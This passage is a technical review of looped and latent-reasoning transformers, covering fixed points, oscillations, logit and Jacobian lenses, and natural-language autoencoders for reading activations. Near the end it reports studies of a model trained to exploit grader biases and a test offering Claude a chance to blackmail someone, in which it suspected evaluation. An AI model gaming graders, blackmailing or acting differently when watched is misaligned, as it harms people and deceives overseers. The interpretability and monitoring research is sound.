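Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems, each followed by its reference solution. The models were Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary one-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had converted to use loops. The team measured how far each layer's activation was from its value at loop 128. This distance soon became very small in Huginn, Parcae and Retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's activations kept drifting. Ouro was trained with only four loops, far fewer than 128, but Parcae was trained with an average of eight and still settled.

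In the three models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point. For example, suppose a loop has two layers, where the first halves its input and the second adds 3. If the loop starts at 6, the activation is 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second in every loop. Each layer's output stays the same from loop to loop, even though the activation keeps moving between 3 and 6. Blayney and colleagues proved that if a block with any number of layers returns a state unchanged, every layer inside it repeats its output exactly. They also proved that attention patterns can change only slightly once the activations have nearly stopped changing from loop to loop, so further loops mostly repeat the same computation.

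Finding that successive states are close together isn't enough to show that a path settles, as Ouro illustrates. The distance between its successive loops also falls to a low level, but small steps can still add up. If a state moves in a straight line by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, it moves only 0.01 at step 100, but it travels another 2.3 by step 1,000 and never settles.

Geiping and colleagues had seen Huginn's states circle ("orbits") or slide steadily in one direction ("sliders") on some tokens. Blayney and colleagues found that this is rare. Across the GSM8K test set, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. With a long system prompt describing Huginn's personality, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of problems had at least one such token. Padding of the same length raised the share only to 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

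These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, as they acknowledge. They count a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its final state. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of about 18°, so a small orbit could count as a fixed point.

### Why feeding the question back in helps

Blayney and colleagues tested which design choices make a model settle by building 12-layer looped models with random weights. They varied the placement of the normalisation steps, which control the size of the activations, and whether the model used input injection, which feeds the question into the block again at every loop. Every design was unstable without input injection. Adding it made most of them settle, but the design with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps stayed unstable.

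One of the unstable designs appeared to settle when measured by cosine similarity, because its activations kept growing. Each new update therefore became small compared with the total and hardly changed the total's direction.

The equation from the first section explains part of the effect of input injection:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + a nonlinear remainder

Without injection or normalisation of the residual stream, each loop keeps the old state and adds an update. The matrix A is then the identity, whose spectral radius is 1, so the linear part never shrinks an old error. With injection, a learned matrix combines the state with the question, and A is part of that matrix. In large models, standard random weights give A a spectral radius below 1.

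The radius was still below 1 after training. Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a similar conversion of TinyLlama, 0.52 in one of OLMo-2, and 0.24 in Huginn. But they warn that the equation holds only for Parcae and the retrofitted models. Huginn and Ouro normalise the residual stream, so the figure for Huginn doesn't have the same meaning.

Even where the equation holds, a radius below 1 for A doesn't guarantee that the whole model settles, because the radius describes A alone and an error also passes through the nonlinear remainder. Retrofitted Llama's radius of 0.48 doesn't mean that its errors halve at every loop, as they do in the one-number example. If the remainder added a slope of 0.6 at the fixed point of a one-number system, each loop would multiply the error by 0.48 + 0.6 = 1.08, and the error would grow.

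*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with a state of eight numbers. Each loop multiplies the old state by 0.368 and adds a nonlinear term with an adjustable strength, called the gain. The state settles at a gain of 0.25 but circles indefinitely at 0.8, although the linear part is the same. A standard mathematical condition guarantees settling only for gains below 0.117, so a system can settle without meeting it.

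### Same accuracy, different dynamics

Training for the same task doesn't ensure the same dynamics either. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained 15 tiny looped transformers, each with 16 numbers per state, to decide whether a signal was positive or negative. In some trials the signal disappeared partway through, and the network had to retain its decision. The linear part of every network had a spectral radius of 0.90, and all 15 answered every test case correctly.

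Kim then strengthened the evidence against a decision and followed the fixed point that represented that decision. In some networks, this fixed point met an unstable one and both vanished, which forced the state to move to the other decision. In others, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state circled without settling. One such network took about 42 loops to complete each circle. In still others, the fixed point stayed stable throughout. The outcome depended mostly on the random initial weights. Of ten networks trained on the same version of the task, five lost the fixed point, one circled, one kept the fixed point stable, and three had only one stable state to begin with.

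The differences affect how long an answer takes. If the fixed point vanishes, the state moves slowly through the place where it used to be. When the evidence is barely above the threshold for changing the decision, cutting the amount above the threshold to a quarter doubles the number of loops needed. If problems vary evenly in difficulty, doubling the maximum number of loops therefore leaves about a quarter as many unsolved. Kim predicted these numbers from derivatives of the trained network, without fitting anything to the measured times, and the predictions matched the measurements within a few percent. The circling network did not follow this pattern. These are very small networks with a one-bit answer, but they show that neither the architecture nor the accuracy is enough to infer how a looped model reaches its answers.

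Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of stability on language modelling more directly. They trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A. They trained the models with up to 16 loops, then ran them for up to 128. With ρ = 1, the activations kept growing and the model's predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, prediction quality stayed constant, and each layer's attention behaved much as it had during training.

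This is good evidence that stability lets a model run longer without damage, but not that longer runs improve the answer. Blayney and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether settling is desirable for reasoning or restricts it.

### How a slow oscillation delays everything else

A state can also settle much later than most of its parts would on their own. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied this in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM, 7 million parameters) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 27 million), two small networks for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Neither is a language model.

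Near a fixed point that gives the right answer, Park and Rusch used the Jacobian to find the slowest oscillation. They then divided the error into u, the part that measures this oscillation, and e, everything else:

u(t+1) = S·u(t)
e(t+1) = M·e(t) + K·u(t)

The oscillation, u, follows its own rule, S, but it also affects the rest of the state, e, through K. Suppose these are all single numbers, with S = −0.9, M = 0.5 and K = 1. Without the oscillation, e would shrink to about a millionth of its size in 20 steps. But if u starts at 1 and e at 0, the oscillation raises e to 1 after one step, and the size of e is still about 0.09 after 20 steps.

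Park and Rusch proved that if the oscillation decays more slowly than the rest, the rest takes on the slower rate. The number of steps until the error stays below a small value δ is roughly

log(1/δ) / (−log r)

where r is the factor by which each step shrinks the oscillation. For δ = 0.01, this gives about 44 steps at r = 0.9 and 7 at r = 0.5. (The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the starting state and the strength of the coupling.) At r = 1, the oscillation never decays and the state never settles.

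To test this on the actual networks, they took states that had already come close to a fixed point, multiplied u by 1, ½ or 0, left e unchanged, and let the original network continue from there. They had used the Jacobian to predict how e would respond and how many steps they would save, without fitting anything to the later path. Both predictions closely matched the results, and the decoded answer stayed the same.

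This is better evidence than a plot of an oscillating path, because only the oscillation was changed. The same theory also worked for two different kinds of movement. FPRM's slow oscillation switches sides at almost every step, while HRM's oscillation turns by a median of only 3.9° per step.

Factoring out the oscillation moderately lowered the median settling time, from 218 to 162 layer passes in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. Park and Rusch analysed only fixed points where the slowest movement is an oscillation, so their results don't show how common such points are.

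### Removing an oscillation too early

An oscillation that delays the end of a computation may still be useful earlier. To test this, Park and Rusch halved the oscillating part of every update in FPRM, starting before or after the answer stopped changing. For comparison, they removed the same amount of movement along a direction that does not oscillate.

| Intervention | Change in final accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
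| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaken the oscillation early | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Remove as much other movement early | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Weaken the oscillation late | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Weakening the oscillation early also delayed the answer. The evidence for harm is modest, since the intervals for the two early interventions overlap. Park and Rusch also had to estimate the oscillation from the network's recent updates, because the Jacobian at the fixed point may not describe a state still far from it. The oscillation they weakened early may therefore differ from the one they found near the end. Still, it would be risky to weaken every oscillation on the assumption that it is unnecessary.

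Their own solution was a new network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR). It treats the numbers for each token as pairs and can rotate all of a token's pairs by the same angle. The design ensures that this rotation changes neither the output nor the rest of the computation. To decide whether to stop, QRR compares successive states after rotating them into the best possible alignment. If each token held only one pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would count as the same state, because a quarter turn takes one to the other.

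| | FPRM, Sudoku | QRR, Sudoku | FPRM, mazes | QRR, mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles on which the network stopped by itself | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Median steps before stopping | 122 | 27 | 36 | 42 |
| Wrong answers among those puzzles | 8.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

QRR has a large advantage on Sudoku but almost none on these mazes, where it takes slightly longer to stop. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the full Sudoku test set, compared with 91.5% for the published version of FPRM. Each layer pass is about 1.5 times slower, but QRR needs so many fewer passes that the median time per run on Sudoku fell from 5.4 to 1.9 seconds.

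The symmetry guarantees only that the permitted rotations can't delay the rest of the state. QRR still has other oscillations, and its design doesn't prevent one of them from becoming a bottleneck. Park and Rusch measured these oscillations and found that none dominated as strongly as in FPRM. QRR also carries part of each update over to the next step, which gives its state a kind of momentum. Without this, its accuracy on Sudoku fell to 87.8%.

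### Do Coconut and CODI have opposite dynamics?

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) applied dynamical systems theory to Coconut and CODI in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, although the theory fits continuous thoughts less well than it fits loops. They ran GPT-2 Small versions of both on all 8,792 GSM8K problems, including the training set, and recorded the six continuous thoughts for each problem. They concluded that CODI is a stable attractor, while Coconut is unstable and expands.

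Their main stability measure is the logarithm of the ratio between successive step sizes:

λ(t) = log(‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖)

The value is negative when the latest step is shorter than the one before and positive when it is longer. CODI's values were negative throughout, while Coconut's rose sharply above zero in the middle of the sequence. The researchers interpret this rise as a phase in which Coconut explores several lines of reasoning. The rise disappeared in a version of Coconut trained with SIM-CoT, which uses an extra decoder to tie each thought to a written step.

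They call λ(t) a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, meaning a substitute that takes less computation. But a Lyapunov exponent compares neighbouring paths, while λ(t) compares the lengths of successive steps along one path, so the two can have opposite signs. Suppose each step turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 2y). Starting from (1, 0), the path moves towards the origin and every step is half as long as the previous one, so λ(t) is ln 0.5, about −0.69. The gap between this path and one starting from (1, 0.001) doubles at every step. The largest Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, about +0.69, and the system is unstable even though λ(t) indicates convergence.

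λ(t) can also indicate instability in a stable system whose input changes. Suppose a state halves at each step and then receives an input of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Starting from 0, it moves to 1, 2.5, 5.25 and 10.6. Its steps get longer, so λ(t) is positive. But the system is stable, because a second path that starts from 1 and receives the same inputs halves its distance from the first at every step. Continuous thoughts could behave like this, since each new thought can draw on a longer sequence.

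The surrogate is easier to justify in a looped model close to a fixed point. The update rule stays the same there, so J multiplies each step just as it multiplies an error, and the ratio of step sizes usually approaches the slowest decay rate active on the path. But a single path still tests only the directions in which it moves.

Adding up the ratios doesn't give a better estimate. Six thoughts have five steps between them and therefore four ratios. In the sum, each intermediate step size appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

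log(last step size / first step size)

The total change in step size depends only on the first and last steps, so sizes of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 4 give the same total as 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Four ratios also can't show what the thoughts would do over a long run.

Duraipandian and colleagues also ran a test that does compare neighbouring paths. They added random noise to the input embeddings, repeated each run three times and measured how far the thoughts moved from their original values. They report results for the SIM-CoT versions, where the relative change was greater in Coconut than in CODI at all three noise levels. They attribute this to Coconut's smaller activations, which make the same disturbance proportionally larger. This result doesn't by itself show that Coconut spreads neighbouring paths apart. For that, the gap between the original and noisy paths would have to grow from one thought to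 the next, and by more than the thoughts themselves grow.

Their other results don't clearly support opposite strategies either. They write in their discussion that correct answers go with more movement in Coconut and with shorter, simpler paths in CODI, but their appendix shows slightly longer paths for correct answers in both. Both models' paths also often reverse direction between steps, though so do paths through unrelated random points. That leaves a difference in step sizes between two GPT-2 models, which could reflect the training methods and reveal little about how either model reasons.

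### Settling on a wrong answer

Duraipandian and colleagues caution that shrinking steps need not lead to a correct solution. The best evidence comes from Sudoku, where answers are easy to check. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's states on very hard puzzles. Some runs quickly reached a fixed point with the right answer. Others stayed near a wrong answer for many steps, then suddenly moved to the right one. Still others settled on a wrong answer for good or never settled.

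For one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped where the network went from many starting states. They found two attractors, one right and one wrong, separated by a clear boundary, and the network moved to whichever was closer. The wrong solution contained few violations of the Sudoku rules, and the number of violations first rose slightly on the way from it to the right one. This may explain why the network gets stuck, although Ren and Liu don't claim that it is minimising violations.

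HRM can also find the right answer and then move away from it. When Ren and Liu gave it almost completed puzzles, it kept the solution only about 75% of the time. Training on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles fixed this, so the instability probably came from the lack of easy examples in training. This change alone raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Accuracy reached 96.9% when they also ran each puzzle with its digits relabelled in several ways, used ten versions of the network saved during training, and took a majority vote. Many of these extra attempts succeed where the original one got stuck, so the starting point must often decide which attractor the network reaches.

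FPRM's results also show that a network can settle on a wrong answer. FPRM stopped by itself on every Sudoku puzzle in the earlier table, but got 8.9% of them wrong. When Park and Rusch put FPRM's repeated block into QRR and kept the momentum, the network again stopped on every puzzle, but got 23.0% wrong. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states with wrong answers "spurious fixed points" and argues that extra computation is useful only if it corrects errors instead of stabilising them.

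Training can make settling a better sign that an answer is correct. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained networks from random starting states and added noise along the way, so that many different paths would lead to the right solution. They tested for settling with the residual, the distance between a state and the result of one more update. In these networks, a lower residual went with a lower error rate, so they could run the same puzzle several times and use the residual to choose between the results without checking the answers. Accuracy reached 99.8% on hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.0% on mazes.

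Huang and colleagues also explain when extra computation should help. If every attractor gives a wrong answer, neither more steps nor more starts will help. If some attractors are right and others wrong, new starts are more useful, because they give the network another chance to reach a right one. More steps help most when the right attractor is easy to reach and the state is already on its way there.

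A low residual indicates correctness here because training on puzzles with exactly one solution made it so. Reading Huginn's residual the same way would be a mistake. Almost all of Huginn's tokens settle, so settling can hardly distinguish the problems it solves from those it gets wrong. Also, in the experiments by Blayney and colleagues, the models were reading finished solutions rather than finding the answers themselves.

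To connect settling with correctness in a language model, researchers would have to compare answers from settled and unsettled states on new problems, and check whether different starting states lead to the same answer. They would also have to show that the steps towards the fixed point carry out the computation. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Inside the Loop*, using a task with known intermediate results. Their looped transformer reads the links of a 16-node ring in random order and has to report which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. It applies a four-layer block eight times.

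Although the training loss did not single out the intermediate nodes, linear probes found them one after another in the looped model, a few layers apart, and found the answer to a four-hop question by layer 16 of 32. In an ordinary 32-layer network that had also learned the task, the probes found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then found all of them within the next five. Sesodia and colleagues then replaced the looped model's state partway through with one from a question about the same ring but a different starting node, and ran the remaining loops. They found that the answer depends on these intermediate states, which measuring settling alone could not have shown.

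## Finding out what a state on the path represents

Sesodia and colleagues could look for each node on the ring because they knew which nodes a correct computation would pass through. Researchers usually lack such a list, and measuring the path can't supply one, because rotating or mirroring a path preserves its lengths and angles but can change the words that the model would assign to its points. For example, swapping the two coordinates of every point in the earlier path (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) gives (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 3). Both paths have an arc length of 7, one right-angle turn and a Menger curvature of 0.4. If the output layer scores one word by the first coordinate and another by the second, the original path ends on the second word and the mirrored path ends on the first.

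Zhou and colleagues found that in real models, too, arguments about different topics had similar curvature if they shared a logical form. To find out what a state is about, researchers have to translate it.

### Reading an activation as words

The simplest way to translate an activation into tokens is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalisation to the activation, multiplies the result by the output matrix W to get a score for every token, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "30", "40" and "plus", with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2) in W. Without the normalisation, the activation (2, 1) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, which a softmax converts to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

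Applying the model's unembedding matrix to the final activation at an ordinary text position gives the model's next-token prediction. A continuous thought also comes from the final layer, but its training doesn't directly require it to resemble a word. The method also ranks tokens for any vector, even a random one, so a plausible word at the top of the list is weak evidence by itself of what the state represents.

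### Searching for a worked solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied vocabulary projection to their Coconut and CODI models on arithmetic, the one task where they had found that the thoughts matter. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut on GPT-2, 3 and 10 ranked second and third for one vector, and 30 ranked first for the next. For a later vector, 5 and 8 ranked second and third, and 40 ranked first for the one after it. Then 30 reappeared in second place, and 70 followed in first.

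A few neat examples like this are easy to find, so they wrote a search that looks for complete solutions. It first checks that the right answer is among the top ten tokens where the model answers. It then looks for the numbers that produced this answer, here 30 and 40, among the top ten at earlier positions, and works back in the same way to the first step, so each number must appear before the result it contributes to. The search ignores operators such as + and × because the thoughts rarely project to them. It accepts any of several valid solutions to a problem, and a looser version can also take numbers directly from the question. The table shows how often the search succeeded when the model had answered correctly.

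| What the search must find | Coconut, GPT-2 | Other three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every number in a valid solution | 65% | 8–17% |
| The same, but the question may supply numbers | 93% | 65–71% |

The headline recovery rate of 65% to 93% comes from the looser version. In Carmen's problem, that version requires recovering only 30, 40 and 70. For a one-step problem whose numbers are all in the question, it requires only the answer, so it succeeds automatically whenever the model is right. The strict version shows that in three of the four models, the intermediate results are readable but the numbers used to calculate them rarely are.

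Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions from other problems of the same length and found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases, so chance doesn't explain the matches.

When the model answered wrongly, the looser search still found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of cases, although an incorrect solution was then more prominent in the projections. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers arises because the search stops immediately if the right answer is not among the top ten tokens, which happened for about half of the wrong answers.

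This search requires the solution in advance, so it doesn't help with monitoring a model on new problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that starts from the thoughts. It takes the highest-ranked whole number for each thought and lists the calculations that could have produced it. For example, 30 could come from 10 × 3 or 40 − 10. To choose between them, the method changes one number in the question and runs the model again. If the question now says a crossword takes 11 minutes instead of 10, a thought computed as 10 × 3 should change from 30 to 33. The method makes three such changes for each step, then joins the confirmed steps into a solution.

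For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when one of the three changes had to work, and for 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so the lack of a readable solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong. For Coconut on Llama, the rate was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

Both methods fail on numbers that span several tokens, because vocabulary projection ranks tokens one at a time. For the second method, the researchers kept only 460 test problems in which every number was different and fit into a single token. The method can also miss a step that turns 20% into 0.2, because it looks for whole numbers.

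The changed questions show that a thought changes with the numbers it should depend on. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this doesn't show the model uses the thought to reach its answer. They also warn that both Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble written steps. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to read.

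### Following Huginn's answer through the loops

A looped model allows a more direct readout, because researchers can stop it after any loop and see what it would answer. Cui and Ye (2026) did this with Huginn on 260 multiple-choice questions in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. After each of 30 loops, they passed the state through the coda, the layers that normally produce Huginn's output, and recorded the probability of each of the four options. They ran every question 25 times, varying the order of the options, and averaged the results.

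When asked how starfish are classified, Huginn first gave all four options similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye found the same phases across their questions and describe them as a search. They count a case as backtracking if one option leads for at least three loops in a row and another later does the same and still leads at the end. This happened in 32% of cases, and in 72% of those, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

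They also replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, so only the right answer was plausible. They define exploration as ending when the model's predictions barely change for three loops in a row. Exploration lasted 54% longer with plausible wrong options than with implausible ones. (They write in the abstract that implausible options shortened it by 54%, but going from 1.54 to 1 is a cut of 35%.) When no option was right, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

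Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking and conclude that changing the answer helps. The new answer was right in 52% of switches. If "34% higher" is a ratio, accuracy without backtracking was about 39%. If it means percentage points, it was 18%, which is worse than guessing.

But the two groups aren't comparable. All the abandoned options in the paper's table are wrong, so either Huginn never left a right answer for a wrong one or the table omits those cases. Dropping a wrong option and picking another at random gives a one-in-three chance of being right, compared with one in four for a single guess, which is already a relative gain of 33%. Huginn chose better than chance after switching, but the accuracy difference between the groups doesn't show that switching improved its answers.

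It is also unclear whether a changing readout shows deliberation. Cui and Ye argue that the readout is exact at every step, because Huginn was trained with a random number of loops and its coda learned to handle all of them. Each readout is what Huginn would answer if it stopped there. But training used about 32 loops on average, so the coda was probably trained much less on states from the first few. Those states have also only just begun to change from random noise. Equal probabilities for four options could mean that the model is considering all of them, or that the state doesn't yet contain enough information to favour any.

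The answer a readout gives can switch without the model reconsidering anything, even if the readout is perfectly reliable. Suppose that after t loops a wrong option has a score of 2(1 − 0.5^t) and the right one has a score of 3(1 − 0.9^t). Both scores rise steadily, towards 2 and 3 respectively. The wrong option leads for ten loops because its score rises faster at first, and the right one leads from the eleventh. This counts as backtracking under Cui and Ye's definition, although the model has not compared the options or rejected one. Huginn's states nearly always approach a fixed point, so many of its switches could happen this way, with quick word associations favouring one answer before slower recall favours another. If so, removing the early favourite from the state should leave the right answer's score rising as before.

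Averaging over answer orders can also produce switches. If some orders settle early on one option and a larger number settle late on another, the leading option in the average changes even if no single run switches.

In earlier work on Huginn, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*) used both vocabulary projection and the coda to look for intermediate results in arithmetic problems. They found only limited evidence of a readable chain of steps. How readable a state was depended heavily on the decoding method and on which layer of the repeated block the state came from. Cui and Ye used one method at one point in each loop, so their experiment couldn't reveal such differences.

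### Correcting for the layers in between

Vocabulary projection has another weakness in a model's middle layers, where activations may use different coordinates from the output layer. In the three-token example, suppose the remaining layers swap the two numbers in an activation. Projecting (2, 1) directly gives "30", but the output layer would receive (1, 2), which gives "40".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer l, the researchers compute how a small change in an activation would change the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones. They average these Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

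J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the activation and t′ is the position where the researchers measure the effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by J(l) and then apply the usual vocabulary projection. In the example, J(l) has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the lens correctly gives "40". If J(l) is replaced with the identity matrix, the lens is the same as vocabulary projection.

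A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word and how the model uses the activation in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. The lens can therefore show a word that the model could use to describe its current state but isn't about to output.

The researchers tested the lens on several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts made little sense in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers they often named relevant concepts, and in the last few they turned into predictions of the next token. When the researchers gave the larger Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in order, followed by the answer, 49.

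### Swapping an unspoken step

The lens assigns each word a direction, called its lens vector. To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers measured how much of two lens vectors an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts to exchange one concept for the other, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, if the first coordinate stood for "spider" and the second for "ant", (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7).

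To answer a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, its top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in the small Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

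The swap might have worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, and tested each kind of swap in several limited ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at a depth about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

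In a further experiment, the researchers found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. This result bears on all the geometric measurements in earlier sections, because a PCA plot or a Euclidean distance could mostly reflect the parts of an activation that matter least for the hidden step.

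Swaps worked worst for number words and best for countries. The researchers tested both, along with months and animals, in 16 kinds of question, and 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the lens directions, or represent them in directions that the lens identifies poorly. Either would limit the lens's use for studying arithmetic.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Given fixed-width text, Sonnet 4.5 broke its own lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the lens vectors for different counts did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer. They conclude that the lens mainly captures information the model can report or use flexibly, and that routine processing often uses information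 the lens doesn't capture. This is why they draw the comparison with global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes some information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Earlier work and open models

How much of this is new is debatable. A community member asked in Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) what distinguishes the work from earlier claims to have read a model's mind. Anthropic's own *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in an older Claude model.

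The earlier work cited in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports this objection. Li and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find the unspoken step in two-step questions, and redirected the answer by changing that step. Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a few examples to predict facts such as which instrument a musician plays. The Anthropic researchers also write that vocabulary projection captures much of the same structure as the lens, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. Finding hidden steps is therefore not new. The more original contributions are the lens, which needs no labelled examples, and the evidence that a small part of each activation has most of the effect on the answer.

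Outsiders can't record Claude's activations, so open models are important for checking the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has readouts for several. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the method, the J++ lens, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6 27B. They found that the Jacobians from some text positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

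These results are presented as preliminary, and the work comes from an Anthropic programme, so it isn't an independent replication. The experiments also study hidden steps across ordinary layers rather than loops. A lens for Huginn would probably need a separate average for each loop, because the amount of computation left changes with each loop.

### Describing activations in sentences

A list of words leaves out how the concepts relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question, a fact or a plan. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to describe activations in full sentences.

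A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction small. The researchers score the result as

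1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

so always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. They first taught both parts with summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised these to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two parts could in principle score well by using a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

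In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates how much internal features contribute to an output.

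The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, this worked about half the time, usually producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

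That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The edit didn't mention a number, so the description must have captured something about why the model chose an even one.

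The verbaliser's main weakness is that its output includes false claims. Its description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text doesn't mention. False claims remained common throughout training. Claims were more often true when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across several tokens. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They had no similar record for checking claims about what the model suspects or plans, which matter most for monitoring hidden reasoning.

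The choice of layer and position also matters here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its grading system. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle revealed this aim. Those from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the aim behind them. In another test, which gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the descriptions showed this. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

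Anthropic nevertheless uses tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work with earlier benefits. Translating activations into text was going better, and the results already supported monitors in everyday use. Lindsey expects reading a model's written reasoning to become less effective, and cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But the team doesn't yet consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

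## Ruling out patterns that the analysis itself creates

The way researchers plot activations can produce smooth curves, reversals and clusters, whatever the model was doing. To check for this, they can run the same analysis on a null model, which is a process with no reasoning. A pattern that also appears there is not evidence of reasoning. Two simple null models, a random walk and a series of unrelated points, reproduce several of the shapes that studies have reported for reasoning paths.

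### Smooth curves from a random walk

In a random walk, each state is the previous state plus a random step:

x(t) = x(t−1) + noise

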